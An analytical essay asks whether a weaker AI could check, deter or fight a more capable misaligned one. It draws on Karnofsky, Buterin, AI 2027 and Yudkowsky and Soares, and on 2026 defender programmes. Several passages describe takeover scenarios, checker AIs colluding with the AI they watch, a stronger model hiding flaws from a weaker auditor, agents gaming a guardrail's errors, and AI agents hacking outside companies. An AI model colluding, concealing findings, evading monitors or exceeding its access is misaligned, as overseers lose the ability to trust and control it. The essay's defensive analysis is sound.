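# Could a Second-Best AI Protect People from a More Capable One?

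## What protection by a weaker AI would require

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that the most capable AI system might one day pursue goals its makers never intended, and might be strong enough to take control of the world from humans. Several companies and governments are building AI, so a common reply is that a balance of power would prevent this. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, lists among the usual questions whether many companies and governments with AI would keep any one actor from bringing civilisation down. A narrower version of the reply is that if the most capable AI turned against humanity, the next most capable one would stop it.

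The leading AI is the most capable system at a given time, together with all copies of it that work towards the same end. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity, likewise count something as a single AI if its parts do not seriously compete with each other. The second-best AI is the next most capable system that a different developer runs or that pursues different ends. A thousand copies of the leading model that share the same goals and guard each other therefore include no second-best AI. If the AIs of two companies agree to pursue a common end, they count as one leading AI.

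An AI is aligned when its goals lead it to act as the people it serves would want, and misaligned otherwise. Those people may be a small group, so an AI can be aligned with one company's chief executive and still be a danger to everyone else.

An outcome is unipolar if one AI holds decisive power and multipolar if several do. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) counts an outcome as multipolar only if the AIs have different goals and none can destroy or control the others. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) divides multipolar outcomes into an oligopoly of a few competing AIs and a "fully diluted" world with a vast number of them.

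*The polarity problem* gives one argument for preferring several superhuman AIs to one. It supposes that any given superhuman AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. A world dominated by one such AI would have about a 10% chance of being safe, while in a world with many, about a tenth of them would be on humanity's side. The essay concludes that the world with many is probably better. This comparison assumes that each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others', but companies that train on similar data with similar methods may all succeed or all fail. It also doesn't establish whether a tenth of the AIs could protect anyone from the rest.

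### The hope and the objection

The strongest form of the hope relies on a weaker AI's self-interest rather than its kindness. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Everything could be a red cube, but both projects need energy, so the two people become rivals for it. Misaligned AIs with different goals would be in the same position. If the leading AI took over, it would control the computers, the energy and the future of every other powerful AI, so even an AI with no interest in people would have a reason to resist. Wu argues that rivals need only enough power to block an attempt at domination, not to conquer the leader, and that they can usually acquire this faster than the leader can acquire the power to dominate. The United States had nuclear weapons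 before the Soviet Union did, but its lead was too small to give it control of the world.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, challenged a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of the scenario's endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objected that the scenario greatly increases the leading AI's powers while everyone else's stay roughly the same. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps by then. He thinks defence is unrealistic only if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even roughly keeps up.

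That view makes him wary of hostility to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. Open weights spread capability, which keeps more runners-up competitive. They also let anyone remove a model's safety training, as users already do.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceded that a friendly rival AI could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, including bioweapons, and deploy them quickly enough. But he doubted that such a rival would exist, because he expected the leading companies to have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business by then. He thought a company that worked to align its AI would probably fall more than three months behind, and he feared that defenders six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, thought a six-month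 lag was tolerable because building physical infrastructure and carrying out a takeover would both take years.

Both sides think that an aligned AI close behind the leader would help. They disagree about how likely such an AI is to exist and how close it would need to be. Knowing that an AI is second-best doesn't settle either question, because it could still be misaligned or too far behind the leader to win.

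### Rank, gap and absolute ability

The phrase "second-best" conflates three properties. Rank is an AI's position when AIs are ordered by capability. The capability gap is how much better one AI is than another, and an AI can rank second whether it trails the first by a week or by a decade. Absolute ability is whether an AI can do a particular job at all, even if another could do it better.

Chess players have a measure of the gap. The Elo system gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. On the usual scale the weaker player's expected score per game is

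1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. At a gap of 100 points the weaker player can expect a score of about 36%, at 200 points about 24%, and at 400 points about 9%. (At 400 the odds are exactly ten to one, which gives 1/11.) A runner-up 100 points behind is a serious opponent. A runner-up 400 points behind mostly loses.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how such gaps affect results in one game. He trained about 200 AIs to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and had them play each other at many stages of their training. An AI trained with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two games in three. Ten times as much computation gave an AI a lead of about 500 points, which by the formula means the weaker side wins 5% of games. These figures hold for Hex,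 in the range where extra computation still improves play, and Jones wondered whether other games would behave the same way.

Elo ratings are also relative. Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes none of the predictions, so we can't tell from a rating whether a player is good enough for any task outside the game. Jones could tie his scale to an absolute standard because a program called MoHex plays Hex perfectly on boards of up to nine by nine. Nobody has such a standard for sabotage or persuasion. Elo also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks that assumption completely, and superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents that amateurs can beat. A weaker AI might therefore have an unexpected edge over the leading one, or a blind spot that the leading one can exploit.

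For some defensive jobs the capability gap hardly matters, because there is a limit to how well the job can be done. Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom", and tic-tac-toe has none, because a perfect player cannot beat a competent one. Buterin expects software security to end up in a similar state. Once developers can run excellent bug-finding AIs before they release a program, he expects them to find all the bugs in its critical parts, leaving none for an attacker with an even better bug-finder. He makes the same kind of argument about defending against bioweapons. He estimates that better air quality would cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid detection and quarantine by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, which multiply to 18. A disease that each patient would have passed to 15 people would then spread to fewer than one on average, and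 the outbreak would die out however clever its designer was.

But the attacker chooses which disease to use, and may use a different kind of weapon instead. Buterin admits that his figures do not cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). A defence with a fixed ceiling protects people from the attacks it was built for, but the capability gap between the two AIs matters again as soon as the leading one can devise a different attack.

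Intelligence is also only one source of power. Grace points out that money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness bring power too, and that the most intelligent humans do not simply take over. A second-best AI supported by police forces and power companies could hold off a more intelligent AI that had neither. This helps only if the leading AI has not already won such allies. In AI 2027, the leading AI has the trust of its developer and the US government, so it is like a card player, in Kokotajlo's analogy, who has both more skill and a better hand.

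### Five conditions

For the second-best AI to protect people from the leading one, five things have to be true together.

1. The second-best AI wants to protect people, in the sense that its goals lead it to do so. Opposition to the leading AI is not enough. In Kokotajlo's account of AI 2027, the Chinese developer DeepCent has an AI that might compete with the American leader's, but DeepCent raced just as hard and its AI is misaligned as well. The two AIs can make a deal that leaves humans out.

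2. It notices in time. The biological weapons in the scenario spread silently through almost the whole population before a chemical spray triggers them, and most people die within hours. A rival that learned of the weapons from the deaths would be too late. Buterin's remedy is constant genetic sequencing of viruses in the environment, which has to be running before the attack.

3. It is able enough in the contest at hand. Suppose a friendly AI makes the French power grid proof against superhuman hacking. France can still lose the war, Kokotajlo argues, if the leading AI commands an army of robots and drones from the factories of both the United States and China.

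4. It is free and equipped to act. American leaders would not trust an AI adviser that DeepCent had designed, and on Kokotajlo's view they would be right not to, so even a truthful warning from it might go unheard. Sometimes nobody builds the defence in the first place. In the same discussion Yudkowsky asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and why nobody had built one beforehand.

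5. People survive the contest. Two AIs might fight with engineered diseases until the defender won, with few people left to defend. Buterin, for all his optimism about countermeasures, calls a full biological war between AIs extremely dangerous.

Trying to meet one condition can make it more dangerous to fail another. A government that gives the second-best AI control of weapons and power stations makes a lot of progress on the fourth condition. But if that AI turns out to be misaligned, people face a second dangerous AI, which already controls those weapons and power stations.

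Protection requires all five conditions to hold together. If each has a 90% chance of holding, and whether one holds does not affect the others, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For a 90% chance of protection, each condition would need about a 98% chance of holding. If the chance that the second-best AI is aligned is 10%, the figure in *The polarity problem*, the chance of protection falls below 7% even if the other four conditions stay at 90%.

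Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the conditions are unlikely to be independent in practice. If all five depend on the same luck or preparation, the chance that they all hold could be as high as 90%. If each tends to fail when the others hold, it could be as low as 50%. Even 90% is poor protection against a danger that people may face only once, and if a new leading AI appears a year later, the protection would have to work again.

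### Fighting, checking and deterring

How much each condition matters depends on whether people ask the weaker AI to fight the leading AI, check its work, or deter it from attacking.

Fighting is the most demanding role because it begins after the leading AI has acted, at a time and in a domain of its choosing, and requires all five conditions to be fully met. If the capability gap is large enough, no weaker AI can fill this role. *Could a company overpower nations* describes a scenario in which Anthropic's AI, Claude, has left every competitor's system hopelessly inadequate for defence, so people would have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude itself.

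Checking starts earlier, while humans still decide what the leading AI may do. Karnofsky calls this arrangement "AI checks and balances" in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. Some AIs would criticise the plans of others, audit their behaviour at random, examine their inner workings for signs of dangerous aims, and find and patch security holes that a hostile AI could use. His reason to expect honest work is how developers would train them. An AI rewarded only for reporting security holes does badly if it keeps one to itself. If several such AIs compete to find what the others missed, each has even less to gain from silence, because another may report the same hole.

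A checker can be weaker than the AI it checks. Karnofsky sees some advantage in this, because developers might limit a checker in ways that make it both less capable and less dangerous, and because the leading AI would have to deceive a variety of AIs as well as the humans. The fifth condition becomes easy to meet because there is no war to survive. The other conditions matter more, especially whether the checkers report what they find. Karnofsky names two ways this arrangement could fail. The checkers might serve their own goals better by coordinating with the AI they were supposed to watch and keeping quiet about the worst problems. Or the AIs' arguments with each other might become too difficult for humans to judge, as if an eight-year-old had to decide which of two quarrelling adults was lying.

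Deterrence depends on the leading AI judging that an attack is not worth the risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adapts the idea from nuclear strategy to competition between states over AI. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Buterin argues that the AI itself could be deterred, because a high probability of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking.

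A defender doesn't have to be sure of winning to deter an attack. Suppose the leading AI can get 60% of what it wants by keeping the peace, all of it through a successful takeover, and nothing if the takeover fails. Attacking is then the better choice only if its chance of success is above 60%. A defender that cuts that chance from 95% to 50% has done enough, although it would still lose half the wars it fought. The leading AI also has to know about the defence and have something to lose. If it expects its developers to retrain or replace it within the month, peace may be worth almost nothing to it, and then even a 5% chance of success would make an attack worth trying.

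## Proposals to set AI against AI, from OpenAI in 2015 to the defender programmes of 2026

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with more than a billion dollars pledged by Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and other backers. Its co-chairs, Musk and Sam Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted AI to be widespread and intended to make their work available to everyone (*How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over*, 2015). Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil" who used it. Altman replied that most humans are good and that together they contain the bad ones. He expected that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors" in much the same way.

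Altman relied on the defenders' numbers and did not claim that any one of these AIs would be stronger than Dr. Evil's. If ninety people in a hundred are decent and everyone has the same AI, the defenders outnumber the bad actors nine to one and are the stronger side. Altman admitted that this would not protect people against one AI far ahead of all the others. If such an AI went wrong with nothing to counteract it, he said, "we're really in a bad place".

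### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, the blogger who later co-wrote AI 2027, published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) the same month. He complained that Levy, Musk and Altman all talked about who would "use" a superhuman AI, as if it were a microwave. He thought that for anyone at all to control the first one would be more than humanity had any right to expect.

He replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good tests her AI until she is confident it is safe. Dr. Amoral skips the tests and so works faster. If Dr. Good publishes her work before she finishes testing, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the AI on first. Openness narrows the gap between competitors, as Altman wanted, but it also lets the most careless of them determine how soon the AI is switched on.

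Alexander's case depends on two assumptions. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in a very short time. In his example, an AI is as clever as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun on 1 February. He thought this possible because small differences in intelligence can have enormous effects. On a half-joking scale of evolutionary work, he put cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. The last tenth of a point separates a species often eaten by lions from one that passes laws to protect them. If AI moves through that range in weeks, a second-best AI that is a few weeks behind is no use as a defender.

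The second assumption is that a powerful AI will be hard to control. Google can fix its maps after an error sends a driver over a cliff, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist being fixed. Tests of an AI with a cow's intelligence are also a poor guide to how it will behave once it is superhuman, because it will then have many more options.

Without these assumptions, Alexander thought, OpenAI's plan made sense but addressed a fairly mild problem. Microsoft once seemed about to monopolise computing, but competitors overtook it. Governments can also break up or regulate companies. An AI company could overpower the US government only if its AI became strong enough to defeat the military before anyone could react, which again assumes a hard takeoff.

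Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, responded to Alexander's essay in an email to his colleagues, which OpenAI released in March 2024 (excerpted in Willison 2024). He accepted that in a hard takeoff, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AI drew closer.

Since then, the leading developers have been only months ahead of one another. That is closer to the world Altman imagined, and fits neither Alexander's cow nor his comparison with Microsoft. Developers have had less success in controlling their systems. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that he doubted anyone could control far more capable systems, given that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other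 companies at least three times. Many rival systems can therefore stay close to the leader even if none of their developers can reliably control them.

### Zuckerberg's two versions

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an open letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. In the passage that TIME quoted, he wrote that if everyone has similar generations of models, "governments and institutions with more compute resources" can check bad actors with less compute. This claim is narrower than the idea often attributed to him, that widely available AI would police itself.

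In this version the police have the stronger AI. If two groups have the same model, the one with more computing power (compute) has the advantage, because it can run more copies and let each work for longer. A bank with ten thousand copies looking for fraud, for example, would outmatch a fraudster with ten. None of this suggests that a weaker AI can restrain a stronger one, and if compute decides the contest, a misaligned AI with the most compute wins it.

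Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, made a related objection when the letter appeared. He pointed out that not all large actors are benevolent, and he expected authoritarian states to use models like Meta's to strengthen their own power.

Zuckerberg went further two years later in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to superintelligence in general. Many people and businesses would have agents with different aims, which would check each other as competitors do in an economy, and rival laboratories' models would check them too. He thinks the greatest danger is that a leading laboratory trains a powerful model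 and keeps it for itself.

The court analogy works because a judge decides each case and both sides accept the verdict. If one lawyer could bribe the judge or burn down the courthouse, equal legal skill wouldn't guarantee a fair result. Cybersecurity, his next example, has no judge, and equal skill protects people there only if defence is at least as easy as attack.

The essay also contains a serious concession. Zuckerberg supposes that an AI improving itself might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from each gigawatt of electricity. Such an AI could become more powerful than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute. The fraction is easy to work out. If the AI holds a share *s* of the world's compute and everyone else holds the rest, the two sides are equal when

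100*s* = 1 − *s*

so *s* is 1/101, or slightly less than 1%. The calculation assumes that total effective compute decides who is stronger, which is crude, but it shows how little a majority of the hardware would be worth against such an AI.

Zuckerberg first suggests that several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time, so that their AIs could check each other if some were benevolent. But he doubts that anyone can expect benevolence from an AI that people do not direct. He would prefer laboratories to spend enough compute on self-improvement to stay competitive, while devoting most of their compute to people's own goals. This works only if the AIs that serve people receive the same hundredfold gain before the leader can use its advantage.

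In his essay, Zuckerberg argues that billions of people will adopt personal agents only if they trust them, so widespread adoption would mean that developers had solved alignment with individuals' interests. But people can trust an untrustworthy agent, and one that behaved well until it had power would be adopted just as widely. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that the essay treats AI safety as a question of who holds power instead of whether anyone controls the systems. Zuckerberg does ask laboratories to watch self-improving AIs carefully and to coordinate if they see signs of harmful behaviour, but he doesn't say what should happen if the signs appear only after the leading AI has gained its hundredfold advantage.

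### Deterrence between superintelligences

Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist who writes the blog Continuations, argues in *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025) that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) could deter each other as nuclear powers do, even if none of them cared about people. The United States lost its monopoly on the bomb partly because spies passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Once both countries could destroy each other, neither could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself. An ASI considering taking over the world would likewise have to expect other ASIs to attack it.

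Wenger takes his title from Liu Cixin's science-fiction trilogy, in which civilisations hide from each other because any that reveals itself risks destruction by a more advanced one. He expects ASIs to reason the same way. Each would gather enough resources to pursue its aims but not so many that the others noticed.

Deterrence suits a second-best AI because it doesn't require being the stronger side, as long as each side can hurt the other badly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, states make the threats, whereas Wenger leaves that to the AIs, which could react faster than any government.

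But the behaviour Wenger predicts makes the second of the five conditions, noticing in time, harder to meet. If an ASI's best strategy is to stay hidden, its rivals and humans will struggle to tell a modest project from preparation for a surprise attack. Hidden ASIs that deter one another would also be punishing visible expansion rather than harm to people. An ASI could release a disease that killed humans but left every data centre running, and its unaligned rivals might see no reason to respond. Wenger acknowledges that a group of ASIs might act together against humanity.

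In an earlier post, *We Need Actually Open AI Now More than Ever*, Wenger wrote, "The safest number of ASIs is 0. The least safe number is 1." He thinks the odds improve as the number grows. If each ASI has the 10% chance of alignment from *The polarity problem*, again treated as independent, then going from one ASI to ten raises the chance of at least one aligned defender from 10% to about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). It also raises the chance of at least one misaligned ASI from 90% to almost 100%. Whether more ASIs are safer therefore depends on whether one good one can stop several bad ones before any of them does irreparable harm. Wenger's nuclear analogy doesn't show whether this is true of AI, because nuclear deterrence has only had to work among a handful of states whose leaders wanted to survive.

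### A head start for defenders

The proposals so far are arguments about AIs that do not exist yet. In 2026, two companies began giving selected defenders access to some of their strongest models, and these programmes have produced countable results.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced the first in April. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker crash a program, steal its data or take control of it. Anthropic held the model back from general release but gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source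 security groups.

Mythos Preview soon found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line of code that testing tools had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. The developers have fixed all of these flaws.

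In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. By August Anthropic had a successor model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced the model's availability in Claude Security, the company's code-scanning product, and a $35 million fund for open-source software. On 6 October Anthropic opened a programme through which security professionals can apply for access at three levels.

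OpenAI's counterpart, Daybreak, started in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*. In August, OpenAI split it into two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that block much security work for ordinary users. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained for security research and that refuses fewer requests.

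OpenAI tested the models on requests for advanced work, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. Ordinary Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol with Blue access 2.0% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. A defender needs to do this work to find out whether a flaw is dangerous, so safeguards against misuse can stop an AI from defending as well as from attacking. This is a small, measured example of the fourth condition, that the defending AI must be free and equipped to act.

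In August, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved defenders, days after delaying a stronger model, Astra, over its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The defenders therefore had a second-best AI, but it was still useful because the attackers they expected did not have Astra either.

In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026), OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support. The company gave priority to water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks and others with small security budgets. By then, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak.

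### How much the head start has bought

Once defenders patch a flaw, even a more capable AI can't exploit it, so they only have to patch it before attackers use it. In June 2026, Anthropic expected that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. Defenders with early access have that long to reduce the number of flaws those models could exploit.

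Anthropic reported in its *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand software flaws of high or critical severity. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them, especially in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious (high or critical severity). Security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. Anthropic said it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, had confirmed another 827 that it hadn't yet reported, and knew of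 75 patches.

That left 1,282 serious flaws waiting for a fix. If maintainers had kept patching 75 every six weeks, they would have needed about two years to clear them, at least twice as long as Anthropic thought defenders had. The true rate should be higher, because Anthropic published these figures early, expected many more patches soon and had probably missed some that maintainers made without announcing them. But new flaws also kept arriving, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Patches also protect nobody until users install them. The Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, which all work on computer security, concluded in a joint report quoted by CyberScoop that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

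The fastest repairs reported in the update were made with a weaker model. In Claude Security's first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could already buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, without having to go through outside volunteers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 2,100 include flaws of unstated severity. Still, the model that could find fewer flaws led to more repairs because its users had the authority and staff to make them.

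OpenAI pairs its models with human experts, from the security firm Trail of Bits and elsewhere, who check each finding and test a fix before asking a maintainer to review it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects and 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted 458 of the patches, or about 69%, but only about 24% of the issues had led to an accepted patch. Both companies chose and published their own figures, and neither has shown how many attacks it prevented.

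### When the strongest model is the threat

Both companies built these programmes mainly to defend against human attackers who would get a comparable model later. If the strongest model is itself the danger, defenders have no head start, because it has its abilities from the end of training, before any partner receives access. It can also rediscover every flaw that nobody has fixed.

Defenders would also depend on the attacker for their information. Outside firms that examined the flaws Mythos Preview reported could tell which were false alarms, but not whether the model had noticed others and left them out. Many Glasswing partners now use the same model to write their patches, and a misaligned model might write a patch that fixed one flaw but introduced another. No published evidence suggests that Mythos Preview did either, but checking its reports can't rule them out.

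A weaker AI from another developer could help here, and the Firefox figures give a rough idea of how much. Opus 4.6 found fewer than a tenth as many flaws as Mythos Preview, though in a different version of the browser. Suppose that a stronger model deliberately hides 50 flaws and that a weaker one has a 10% chance of finding each, independently of the rest. The weaker model would find five on average. Its chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, and even one might make the developers ask why the stronger model had missed it.

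A clever model would hide only the flaws it predicted the weaker one would miss. If that cut the chance of catching each hidden flaw from 10% to 0.1%, the chance of catching at least one would fall to about 5%. The developers might also take a single omission for an honest mistake. Testers could improve their chances by planting known flaws in the code and counting how many the stronger model reported, as long as the model couldn't distinguish them from real ones.

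OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises Daybreak users to run these models in environments isolated from the open internet and sensitive systems, and to review what the models do. OpenAI published this advice a month after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Governments can also cut off defenders' access to an AI. Anthropic's June page links to a company statement about a US export-control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to defenders again in August, but a water company that builds its security around one AI can lose access to it for reasons unrelated to water or security.

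Flaws fixed before the strongest model becomes hostile stay fixed, provided someone has checked the patches, which is why Buterin's argument for defensive technology emphasizes preparation. With a head start, people can use a trusted AI now to make a less trusted one less dangerous later, and those who finish the repairs before they need them get most of the benefit.

### A guardrail without goals

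Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has proposed a defender that isn't an agent. He and his colleagues described this "Scientist AI" in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Unlike an agent, which chooses actions to achieve a goal, it would have no goals in the world and take no actions there. One part would generate theories that might explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities that reflect its own uncertainty.

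Developers would use the Scientist AI as a guardrail to check the actions an ordinary AI agent proposes, such as running a program or sending an order to a laboratory. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an action will cause serious harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate is above a limit that people have set.

This means the first condition no longer requires the guardrail to want to protect people, because people decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. Having no goals, the guardrail would also gain nothing from secretly colluding with the agent, which is one of the ways Karnofsky feared AI checks and balances could fail. All of this depends on whether developers can train a highly capable predictor that doesn't acquire goals, which nobody has yet shown at the scale of the leading models.

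Bengio told the Guardian in June 2025, when he launched a non-profit called LawZero to develop the idea, that the guardrail should be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hoped to demonstrate the method on smaller models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. A Scientist AI could be second-best in that it couldn't run a company or a war, but it would have to predict the consequences of an action as well as the leading AI does.

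An agent can get harmful plans past even an accurate guardrail by searching for its mistakes. Suppose the guardrail blocks 999 of every 1,000 harmful plans. That might be excellent protection against accidents. But an agent that is trying to do harm, and can predict which plans the guardrail will pass, can consider 10,000 harmful plans and choose from the ten or so that will get through. A more capable agent can consider more plans and better predict the guardrail's mistakes. Developers can make the search harder by limiting how often the agent may try and by shutting it down after a suspicious proposal.

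### AI defence as one layer

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the AI model. A request for a persuasive email often gives a model too little information to determine whether the email is part of a fraud. Email providers, web browsers and banks have more information and can each stop the fraud at a different point. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many of the same defences would work against a misaligned AI. They also recommend controls on AI systems themselves, such as monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access. They would use AI for defence too, for instance to find flaws in software before attackers do, but they would not rely on any single guardrail, so the other defences must still work if the AI fails.

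In such a scheme a second-best AI is useful if it stops some attacks that would get past the other layers, even if it can't defeat the leading AI. If four independent layers each stop 70% of attacks, then 0.3⁴ of them, or about 0.8%, get past all four. If the same attacks get past every layer, 30% get through, as they would with a single layer. A weaker AI therefore adds most when it fails in different ways from the other layers, which is a reason to get it from a different developer and to keep some defences that don't use AI.

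Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about layered AI defences partly because they doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than humans working with AI. If they are right, the defenders will be roughly as capable as the strongest system, and the layers can make up for the weaknesses of each AI. They find the problem of controlling a superintelligence much more frightening. A system that much more capable than its defenders could study all the layers together and look for an attack that none was designed to stop.

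## The argument that rival AIs would side with each other

Any defence that relies on a second AI assumes that the AI will take people's side. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt this. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superhuman AIs that did not care about people would do better by making deals with each other than by helping people against another AI. In Grace's example, the person who wants everything red and the person who wants everything to be a cube compete for energy, but they could agree to divide it.

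### Property rights that leave people out

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, responds to the hope that if many AIs coexist, they will need rules about who owns what, and the same rules might keep people safe. Yudkowsky and Soares are not sure that several AIs of comparable strength will ever exist, but they grant it for the sake of argument.

Suppose two AIs each control something the other could damage. They agree that neither will touch the other's things without first negotiating a trade, so both avoid a destructive fight. People own most of what is on Earth, but this agreement doesn't require the AIs to respect that. If people can't resist much, the AIs would gain nothing by including them in the agreement and would give up most of the planet.

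Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could rob people without losing another AI's trust, just as a farmer can take eggs from a hen without making anyone think he will rob his neighbours. The AI could keep all its promises to other AIs while keeping none to people. They point out that human law protects animals only as far as human values and tastes call for it.

The AIs would also have to keep the agreement, and Yudkowsky and Soares think they could secure it in ways that people can't. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds for honesty. If that proved too hard, they might redesign themselves to make their honesty easier to check, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted to represent them. People couldn't take part, because they couldn't design a mind the AIs would trust or tell an honest design from one made to cheat them.

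*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* claims, more optimistically, that powerful agents with different goals overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance of conflict or indifference. Yudkowsky and Soares expect much the same between AIs. But this helps people only if they are among the powerful agents. A much stronger species can be indifferent to a weaker one and still drive it extinct, as humans did with the dodo.

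On Cold Takes, Karnofsky makes the more limited claim that a balance of power doesn't seem to help if AIs collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them. He does not predict that rival AIs will coordinate, but if they do, he says, what matters is their total number and resources compared with those of people. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year.

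Suppose the leading AI has 300 million copies, the second-best has 200 million, and people have the equivalent of 100 million. If the second-best AI sides with people, the two sides are equal. If it stands aside, people are outnumbered three to one, and if it joins the leader, five to one. A defender that changes sides therefore leaves people worse off than one that does nothing.

### The city governed by mice

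Yudkowsky and Soares compare people's position to that of mice in charge of a city. By law the mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. The humans are supposed to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the mice would end up with little or no real power, though nobody could say when or how they would lose it.

The analogy supports the claim that legal authority is unstable when the people who hold the real power want something else. It doesn't show that AIs will be as far above people as people are above mice, because it assumes that gap. It also leaves out any human who sides with the mice, as a protective second-best AI would side with people. If a tenth of the humans were devoted to the mice and ran the police, the outcome would be much harder to predict. Developers also train their AIs, test them and decide how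 much power to give them, whereas the mice had no part in making the humans.

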